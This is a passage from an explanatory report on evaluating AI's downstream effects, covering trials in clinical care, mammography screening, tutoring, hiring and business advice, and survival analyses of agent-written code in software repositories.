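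| The same fixed tasks for everyone | Developers can't withhold tasks | The tasks may not resemble their usual work |
| Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing | Developers have less reason to withhold particular tasks | More may refuse, and the test needs more people |
| Records of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | Heavy users may differ from others in many ways |
| Questionnaires | They are cheap and reach many people | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
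| Tests of agents working alone | They need no developers who work without AI | Success in a test may not save a developer time |

METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset.

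Even the lower figures may be too high. In the first experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who knew about that finding, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could find public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

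## What trials found about health, learning, hiring and income

A patient may take two weeks to recover, and a new employee may quit after a month, so these outcomes take longer to measure than an online purchase, which a shop can record within minutes. Several research teams have now run trials long enough to measure such outcomes. In most of these trials, the AI assisted a clinician, a teacher or a business owner, so the results also depend on how that person used its help.

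### Diagnosing simulated patients

Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnoses medical cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 21 doctors in the comparison correctly diagnosed 19.9%, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

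These diagnoses were for simulated cases with known answers and immediate test results, so no real patient's health depended on them. Researchers would have to follow real patients to find out how much a more accurate diagnosis helps, because a patient may be unable to afford the test, ignore the advice, or recover despite a wrong diagnosis.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes an officer types during a visit. It shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a serious one. The officer makes every decision.

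An early study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors should make patients healthier, but the size of the benefit depends on how many would have recovered anyway.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult in a randomized trial from April to July 2025. They gave 52 clinical officers access to the tool and had 51 others work without it. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the tool could also use it when treating patients in the control group.

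The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged each reported event. Neither group knew which patients' officers had used the AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23% (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

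The estimate changed direction partly because the 16 clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw percentages mix the effects of the clinic and the AI. The adjustment is sensible, but a result that depends so heavily on it is weak evidence of a benefit.

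The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger effect, a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 18,800 patients per group, four times as many as they had. This figure comes from the sample-size formula for A/B tests, with the researchers' 50% allowance for similarities among one officer's patients. A trial that measured only deaths and hospital admissions could need more than 100,000 patients.

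The immediate measures, by contrast, improved. When physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, the odds that they approved of the diagnosis were 74% higher in the AI group, and the odds that they approved of the treatment plan were 71% higher.

Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so a better plan in the notes did not necessarily mean better care for the patient. Agweyu and colleagues also tracked several specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics and whether malnourished children saw a nutritionist, and found no clear improvement in any of them.

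One way around this problem is to have a physician see the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after AI feedback. Physicians who had treated the same patients then assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

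Officers also often did not fully follow the AI's advice, which a better model alone would not fix. In a review of 1,000 red alerts at Penda, physicians rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%.

Two weeks of follow-up may also have been too short. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that a child would have gone home undiagnosed if AI Consult had not prompted a second look. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If the child had gone home and felt no worse for two weeks, the trial would probably have recorded no treatment failure. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, or how often a false alarm sends a healthy child to a specialist.

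The trial found a small saving. Antibiotics cost 15 cents less per patient in the AI group, while the model cost 4 cents. Two of the study's authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Swedish researchers had to wait much longer for their outcome. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed 105,915 women who enrolled in 2021 and 2022 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI helped radiologists detect cancers and determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

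Mammography screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and it caused no more false alarms and left radiologists with less to read. The downstream outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These are often cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

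The difference in size between the two results is clearer in counts than in percentages. Based on the percentages, AI-supported screening found about 338 cancers and ordinary screening about 262, a difference of 76. Interval cancers, which turn up between screenings, numbered about 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11. The 95% confidence interval for interval cancers runs from about 35% fewer with AI to 18% more.

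The next screening might have found some of the other 65 or so cancers, in which case finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have made the woman ill, and treating those does harm. Researchers could learn more from the next round of screening, which should find fewer cancers if AI mostly found them early.

The detection rate isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. If AI had found the same 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, the rate would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%.

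A trial would need about 640,000 women per group, twelve times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a 12% fall in an outcome as rare as interval cancer. Gommers and colleagues aimed only to check that interval cancers did not rise by more than a limit set in advance. The trial met that aim, which is useful to a health service short of radiologists. The result doesn't establish that women live longer, since even interval cancers are only a proxy for deaths.

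### Two trials of AI tutors

Two randomized trials of AI tutors in schools, both reported in 2026, had very different results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion. The other classes had their usual lessons. An outside company tested the students before and after, and calculated their scores without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

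Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google and Fab AI say the gain equals more than a year of typical progress, but that figure is high partly because students in poorer countries tend to progress slowly.

Students with higher starting scores gained more. The gain rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation a student started above the average. If the same pattern holds below the average, a student who started one standard deviation below it gained only about 0.06.

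In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning website Khan Academy, at 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. The students were behind in mathematics and attended remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy, where Khanmigo gave hints but not answers. In the other grades, students had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

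Scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year across the trial, and by 0.08 in the second year. Khan Academy would achieve about the same gain without its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The estimated gain in the trial was 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice, while an earlier study of the website without Khanmigo found 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms.

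Although 96% of students had tried Khanmigo, that figure alone would be a misleading measure of its success. The typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and some were replies like "idk".

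Students leave the remedial sessions when their scores improve, so if a tutor works, the strongest students stop attending. Oreopoulos and Low therefore included everyone who had ever joined, although 40% had left by the last term. Among those still attending, the students with Khanmigo had significantly lower starting scores than the comparison group. The estimated effect was about the same with or without the students who had left, but if the tutor had been more effective, comparing only those still attending would have been more misleading.

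### Why the tutors' results differ

Teachers were present in both school trials, so supervision alone doesn't explain why the trials differed, but the teachers had different roles. In Sierra Leone, they planned lessons around Gemini, wrote the opening prompts and discussed the results with the class. In Tennessee, students worked through their own exercises and chose whether to ask the tutor for help.

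Some evidence suggests that this kind of structure matters even without AI. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 schools in India that all had Khan Academy, and found that more support in using it improved learning.

Time spent using the tools may explain only part of the difference in results. Students in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, while those in Tennessee spent about 11 hours on Khan Academy in the second year. At Tennessee's rate of progress, another four hours would have added only about 0.03 standard deviations.

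The number of messages doesn't explain much either. In Tennessee, students whose messages the researchers could analyse sent about 160 each over the second year, though a few heavy users raise this average. In Sierra Leone, students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. If students wrote half of them, each pair sent about 130. The content of the messages may matter more. Google and Fab AI classified 91% of the Sierra Leone conversations by volume as efforts to understand the material or build skills, although the two trials categorized messages differently.

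Tennessee students used Khanmigo no more after Khan Academy made it open by default in January 2026, which suggests that they hadn't been ignoring the tutor because it took a click to open. LA School Report describes a different AI tutoring programme that students at other schools used for two to five minutes a week, when the schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

The comparison groups also differed. Many of the Tennessee students without Khanmigo already had software that adapted to their level. The comparison students in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers, so a tutor could help more there.

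The size of a standard deviation also depends on which students are counted. The second-year gain in Tennessee is 0.08 standard deviations when measured against the spread of scores among all students at the schools, but 0.12 against the narrower spread in the comparison group. The Sierra Leone estimate is so uncertain that chance could account for the whole difference between the two school trials.

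An AI tutor can also leave students worse off, possibly because they let it do the thinking. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam they took without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. A developer who looked only at the practice problems would have concluded that the unrestricted version helped students learn.

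The trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee both measured learning soon after students used the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low checked whether the first-year gains lasted through the summer holiday. They found no gains afterward, but the original gains were so small that the researchers could not tell whether students had lost them.

### Job interviews by an AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a trial in which an AI agent took over a whole task, the job interview, from human recruiters. The researchers worked with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines, which received about 70,000 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardized test.

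Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those a person interviewed, an increase of 12%. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Among everyone assigned to an AI interview, 18% more started work and 17% more were still employed a month later.

Recruiters gave higher scores to applicants the AI had interviewed than to those they had interviewed themselves. The AI may have drawn out better information, since its interviews covered more topics, or recruiters may have been more lenient when judging somebody else's interview. The employment figures are some evidence against leniency, which would probably have let in weaker candidates who failed the final checks or soon quit. Instead, the number of people still employed after a month rose by more than the number of offers.

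Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in the revised study that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, which is also evidence against leniency.

The company hired more people who stayed for a month, its measure of hiring quality. That measure is less informative about whether applicants benefited, since they may have wanted a job that would last for years or pay more. Applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally, though they found the AI less natural. When they could choose, 78% chose the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI also reported gender discrimination less often (3.3% compared with 6.0%).

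The AI interviews also had drawbacks. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7%. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview. That would use up some of the time the company saved. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory role at the company after the study ended.

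Recruiters decided whether each applicant was good enough rather than picking the best few, so an offer to one person did not directly take a place from another. If a company had a fixed number of vacancies, better interviews might change who was hired without increasing the number of people hired.

### Business advice in Kenya

An adviser can affect someone's income only if the person acts on the advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 small business owners in Kenya, half of whom could ask a GPT-4 business adviser for help over WhatsApp. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used a system like ChatGPT.

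The researchers found no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Businesses that had been stronger beforehand did about 15% better with the adviser, while weaker ones did about 8% worse. If the two groups were equal in size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to detect because small-business income varies so much.

The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice. Their results differed because of which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. Experts grading the adviser's answers would therefore have given about the same marks for both groups, and could not have predicted that the weaker owners would lose money.

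Comparisons between subgroups are less reliable than the overall result, and the trial tested a 2023 model. Newer models may give better advice, but owners would still have to choose which advice to follow. An adviser that knew more about each business might help by suggesting fewer changes, or by warning a struggling owner against an expensive one.

### Comparing the immediate and later results

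The immediate measures in these trials range from diagnoses to hours of use, so agreement here means only that the immediate and later results were in the same direction.

| Study | What the AI did | Immediate measure | Downstream outcome | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Nori | Diagnosed simulated cases alone | Far more correct diagnoses than physicians | None, because there were no patients | Cannot be compared |
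| Agweyu and colleagues | Checked clinical officers' notes | Better recorded diagnoses and treatment plans | No significant change in treatment failure | Differed, though a small benefit is possible |
| Gommers and colleagues | Assisted radiologists | More cancers found at screening | 12% fewer interval cancers, not statistically significant | Same direction, but uncertain |
| Google and Fab AI | Tutored pairs in teacher-led lessons | 69% of students used it for at least 12 hours | Test scores 0.26 standard deviations higher | Agreed |
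| Oreopoulos and Low | Tutored students who asked for help | 96% of students tried it | Small gains, similar to practice without AI | Differed |
| Bastani and colleagues | Helped high school students without restrictions | More practice problems solved | Worse results in an exam without the AI | Differed |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Conducted interviews, while recruiters decided | 12% more job offers | 17% more people employed after a month | Agreed |
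| Otis and colleagues | Advised business owners | Similar advice for stronger and weaker owners | No detectable average effect on revenue and profit | Differed, with gains for stronger owners and losses for weaker ones |

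## Following agent-written software after it is merged

METR found that randomized trials of coding agents have become hard to run because many developers will no longer do half their work without AI. Researchers can partly make up for this by using software's unusually good records. Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every change with its date and author. Open-source projects make these records public, so researchers can pick a line that an agent wrote a year ago and find out who changed it, when, and often why.

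A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and the project adopts the change by merging it. METR's study of maintainers' decisions ended at the merge decision, but people use the changed software only after the merge, and many faults appear only then.

The records don't show what would have happened without the agent. The most productive developers may adopt agents first, and their projects would have grown faster anyway.

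### Merged pull requests at Microsoft

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies how Microsoft introduced two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Engineers type requests in a text window, and the agents edit files and run programs. Microsoft's engineers already had AI that completed their code and answered questions, so the study measures what the agents added beyond those tools.

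A simple comparison of output before and after the rollout would mix the agents' effect with holidays, deadlines and reorganizations. Murphy-Hill and colleagues instead used a synthetic control, which estimates what the adopters would have produced without the agents from the output of people who never used them. It works like this:

1. Select the engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026 and had recently been merging pull requests.
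2. Take a sample of engineers who never used either agent, split it at random into ten groups, and calculate how many pull requests each group merged per person per day.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the adopters' daily figure from those of the ten groups, using the 461 days before the rollout.
4. Use the model to predict the adopters' output over the next 115 days, and compare the prediction with what they merged.

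Suppose the adopters had always merged about 20% more pull requests than the other engineers. If the others averaged 0.5 a day in February, the model would predict 0.6 for the adopters. If the adopters actually merged 0.75, the estimated effect would be a 25% increase.

The estimated increase was 24.0% (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). It was 29.4% in February (about 18% to 44%) and 20.0% in March and April (about 7% to 36%). Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no statistically clear decline between the two periods, but the intervals are wide enough that a real decline is possible.

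The method accounts for events that slow both groups, such as holidays, but not for events that affect only the adopters. To look for such events, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%, so the two groups were not obviously diverging in the autumn. But some engineers may have tried an agent in January because they were about to start a project with a lot of coding, which this check could not detect. The other engineers may also have merged fewer pull requests because they spent more time reviewing the adopters' extra ones, which would make the estimate too high.

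A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more when they used one on at least five, than in weeks when they used none. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this as an association, because the kind of work an engineer has that week may affect both agent use and the number of pull requests merged. In the same kind of comparison, Copilot CLI was associated with a 24.9% increase and Claude Code with an 11.4% increase. The researchers, who work for GitHub's owner, Microsoft, suggest that engineers may have used the two agents for different tasks.

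They also caution that a merged pull request "is not the same as the value it delivers". Engineers can raise the number of merged pull requests by splitting one change into several. A pull request that introduces a bug and another that fixes it count as two. Some engineers said in a survey that they now made changes they would never have attempted before, such as splitting a huge set of tests into five files. Such a change may well make the project easier to maintain, but the count would rise by the same amount if it didn't.

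### Faster work and more complicated code

Earlier evidence on AI coding tools was less encouraging. He et al. studied 807 repositories to see what happened after projects adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. According to Murphy-Hill et al., developers at first made more commits (recorded sets of changes) and wrote more lines of code, but this gain shrank in the second month and was gone by the third.

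*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Cursor study found 30% more warnings from programs that check code for likely faults, and a 41% rise in cognitive complexity, a score of how hard code is to follow. These increases outlasted the speed gains and slowed later work.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest two reasons why Microsoft's gains lasted longer. The agents of 2026 are newer than the 2024–2025 version of Cursor in the earlier study. The Cursor study also averaged over whole repositories, where less interested users may have joined the enthusiastic early ones, while Microsoft's followed the same engineers throughout. The results may also differ because one study counted merged pull requests and the other counted commits and lines. Microsoft's study did not measure complexity, so we don't know from it whether the same problem was building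 up there.

The damage may depend on how a team sets up its agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for files that give AI tools coding standards and other instructions. After open-source projects adopted agents, commits rose by 28% to 38% whether or not a project had such files. But among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% without the files and 27% with them.

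The instruction files may not have caused the difference, because a team that writes down its standards may also review code more carefully. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe their results as "hypothesis-generating". A trial could test whether the files help by giving them to randomly chosen projects. If they do, adding a few pages of instructions would be an easy remedy.

### How survival analysis works

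Researchers follow the code itself using survival analysis, a method that medicine uses to study how long patients live. A line of code "survives" until someone changes or deletes it. A simple count of changed lines would be misleading, because a line merged a year ago has had more time to change than one merged last month.

Suppose researchers follow 100 lines, and 10 of them change in the first month. Another 40 joined the project only a month before the study ended, so nobody knows what will happen to them next. Of the remaining 50 lines, 5 change in the second month. A simple count gives 15 changed lines out of 100. Survival analysis instead multiplies the shares that survived each month, 90% × 90% = 81%, and estimates that 19% of lines change within two months. In general, the estimated share of lines that survive to time t is

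S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

where, for each point up to t at which lines change, d is the number that change and n is the number still unchanged and under observation just before.

Researchers usually compare two groups using a hazard ratio, which is the rate of change among the surviving lines of one group divided by the rate in the other. If 2 in 1,000 surviving human-written lines change on a given day, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means that 3 in 1,000 surviving agent-written lines of the same age change that day. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

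Programmers also rewrite good code to add features, so a change is not necessarily a sign of bad code, and researchers need to know why each line changed. A bad line can also survive for years because nobody uses that part of the program.

### More fixes for agent-written code

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, applied this method to 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They identified agents' work by the names and signatures agents leave on commits, then traced each line until someone changed it or the study ended. They classified the purpose of each change with rules about the files and the commit message, and used a language model for unclear cases.

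Xia and Miller found no clear difference in how often agent-written and human-written code changes. When they compared lines of the same age in the same repository, the hazard ratio was 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45. By the end of the study, 75.8% of agent-written lines and 65.6% of human-written lines had survived, but agent-written lines tended to be newer, and projects differ in how often they rewrite code.

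They did find a difference in fixes. Their paper contains two figures for it, which come from different models:

- Fixes arrived at a 49% higher rate for agent-written lines (hazard ratio 1.49, interval 1.05 to 2.12). This model compares only the lines that nobody has changed yet.
- The figure in the paper's introduction is 46% (ratio 1.46, interval 1.02 to 2.08). This model compares how fixes build up among all lines, and allows for the fact that a line someone has already rewritten for another reason can no longer receive a fix.

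The two models give similar estimates, and both intervals narrowly exclude the possibility of no difference. The absolute difference is small. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines, a difference of 13 lines per 1,000. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written code, and agents made the rest.

Fixes also became more common as agents wrote more of a project. When agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a fix were about 8% higher. Some of the code counted as human-written was probably written by AI that left no signature, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

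Xia and Miller then asked why agent-written code needed more maintenance in some projects than in others. The clearest pattern was that in projects that merged a larger share of their pull requests without review, agent-written lines changed faster relative to human-written ones, by about 6% for each additional 10 percentage points. This measure includes changes of every kind, so it doesn't show that unreviewed code needed more fixes, though it makes sense that reviewers would catch problems that someone would otherwise have to deal with later. The interval for the estimate barely excludes no effect, and the model's six project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

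The paper reports that weak testing also seemed to increase the burden, though not significantly. In its table, however, projects that changed more test files had a heavier burden, which suggests the opposite.

### The same code in 88 analyses

Researchers disagree about whether agent-written code lasts longer than human code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) investigated whether this disagreement is about the agents or only about how to measure them. They varied nine choices that researchers have to make when analyzing the same 854,139 lines of code, which people and agents had added to 215 repositories in 2,802 merged pull requests. They then combined the choices that affect survival into 88 analyses. Half covered Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, and half covered four agents that people supervise more closely: GitHub Copilot,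 Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

Twenty-two of the analyses of Devin compared its code with human code from all the repositories. The result depended heavily on the method used to calculate the margin of error.

| How the analysis treats lines | Devin's code changed sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Lines from one pull request belong together | 9 | 13 | 0 |
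| Lines from one repository belong together | 3 | 18 | 1 |

Grouping matters because one decision can change many lines at once. In the lingo.dev project, one commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written to make them pass an automatic check. An analysis that treats each line as independent would count this commit as 128 separate pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last.

Results also vary widely between projects. In one repository, people or agents later changed 17% of the lines from supervised agents and 93% of the human-written lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. A study with a few more projects of either kind could reach the opposite conclusion, no matter how many lines it covered.

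When Rahman and colleagues treated Devin's lines as independent in their main data, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio was 0.88 to 0.91, which looks like firm evidence that Devin's code lasts longer. When they grouped the lines by repository, the interval was 0.43 to 1.89. On the scale the model uses, the first interval is almost 50 times too narrow. Since a margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the hundreds of thousands of lines were about as informative as a few hundred independent ones.

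The researchers also shuffled the labels "Devin" and "human" among the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses. With lines grouped by repository, about 35% of the shuffles produced at least three results in which code labeled "Devin" changed sooner. Chance could therefore explain the three such results in the table.

One pull request influenced Devin's result almost as much as the method did. It contained 36,537 lines, or 42% of everything Devin wrote in the data, and hardly any of them changed. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 with this pull request included and 1.42 without it. When the researchers gave equal weight to every pull request instead of every line, the ratio was 1.19. If even about half the difference between these ratios and 1 were real, it would matter to a project, but none of the three was statistically clear.

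Comparing code within the same repositories is fairer, and Rahman and colleagues found no difference between Devin's code and human code in any of their 22 analyses of this kind. But only 31 repositories contained both, so the analyses could have reliably detected a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

The results for the supervised agents were more consistent. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses, showed no clear difference in 19, and changed sooner in one. Most of the difference came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any moment than human-written lines in the same repositories.

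### Disagreement about fixes

Rahman and colleagues could not confirm that agent-written code needs more fixes. When they approximated Xia and Miller's method on their own data, the hazard ratio for fixes was 0.68 with commits classified mainly by keywords and 1.37 with commits classified by language models. Neither result was statistically significant.

Keywords are a poor guide to what a commit does. The message for the commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines began with "fix:", so the keyword rules counted it as repairing a defect. Two of three language models classed it as an improvement to existing code. The keyword rules agreed with human labels at a kappa of only 0.38, compared with about 0.7 for the language models. Two people who labelled the same commits agreed at 0.68.

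This weakens Xia and Miller's finding but does not refute it. Their classifier agreed with a person at 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits, so it was probably much better than the keyword rules in the later study. The data also differ, because Rahman and colleagues followed code merged before August 2025, while Xia and Miller included newer code from projects that used agents regularly.

The same differences may explain why the studies disagree about who maintains the code. Agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines in Xia and Miller's data. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the later commits that changed such code, or 83.7% when the researchers also counted commits that credited an agent as co-author. Xia and Miller's figure may be more relevant to a company that uses agents heavily.

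### A checklist for later studies

Rahman and colleagues turned their results into ten recommendations.

| Decision | Recommendation | Effect in their data |
|---|---|---|
| Following a line | Track the line itself when it moves, and compare a second method | When they tracked lines by number, only 36% of the changes they recorded had really happened |
| Files and weights | Leave out third-party and generated files, keep all other lines, and report results per line and per pull request | With those files, the share of human lines that changed rose from 25.0% to 46.5% |
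| What counts as a change | Report edits, deletions and changes of spacing separately | 18.8% of edits changed only the spacing |
| Reason for a change | Use language models instead of keywords, and check them against human labels | Only the keywords suggested that Devin's code changed for different reasons |
| Comparison | Compare code within the same repositories, and report the smallest difference the study could detect | Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 across all repositories and 1.06 within them |
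| Margin of error | Group lines by repository | The number of analyses in which Devin's code changed sooner fell from 15 to 3 |
| Observation window | Report the window and which pull requests it excludes | Requiring eight months of follow-up removed 62% of Devin's lines |
| Who makes later changes | State what the study counts, for how long, and how it identifies agents | Agents' share of later work on Devin's code ranged from 5.7% to 29.9% |
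| Timing | Check whether the hazard ratio changes over time, and test any surprising period on other repositories | Devin's code seemed to change sooner in the first week, but this failed to recur in five tests |
| Reporting | Publish the results of all reasonable combinations of choices | Different combinations supported opposite conclusions about Devin |

A company with its own repositories can follow most of this advice more easily than an academic can, because it knows which code its agents wrote and can ask its engineers why they changed a line. It still can't treat 100,000 lines from three projects as 100,000 independent results.

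### Comparing five agents

Another way to detect failure is to look for reverts, in which a project undoes a change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests by five agents and by people, and checked for reverts within 90 days of each merge.

| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
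| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Kraishan concludes that which agent a project uses matters more than whether it uses one. That may be true, but developers chose the agent for each task and may have given Codex smaller or safer ones.

The projects differed too. All the human pull requests came from 810 repositories that also contained agents' work, but those repositories supplied only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. So at least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests in the table must have come from projects with no human comparison. Kraishan also identified reverts from the wording of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method would miss cases where a project rewrote the code without saying so, and it might count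 a revert of somebody else's change to the same file.

Kraishan measures later activity by follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, which can favor larger pull requests. Claude Code had a median of 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people, but its typical pull request was also almost ten times as large, at 495 lines compared with 52. At those sizes, both figures work out to between two and three follow-up commits per pull request. When Rahman and colleagues approximated Kraishan's comparison on their own data and allowed for differences between repositories, no agent differed clearly from people.

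Kraishan's conclusion about security was also the opposite of Xia and Miller's. Kraishan found suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Xia and Miller's scanner raised 14% more security warnings per line for agent-written code than for people's code, and the number of serious warnings was 51% higher. The studies used different tools, periods and units, and neither confirmed that an attacker could exploit what it found. Kraishan's pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about the agents that developers use now.

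### What programmers understand afterwards

If people still do much of the work on agent-written code, it matters whether they understand it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a randomized experiment on this with 54 computer science students. Each had 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe in which players place two symbols per turn on a 5×5 board.

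Half the students had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both systems used GPT-4.1. Nobody told the students that a test would follow.

The students then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it. The questions covered which functions the code contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button to their own game, with only the chatbot to help.

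Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately than students with the chatbot, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on understanding their code. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 79% of the students with the chatbot understood their code better than the average student with the agent. The agent group did only slightly better when adding features, even though they started from better code.

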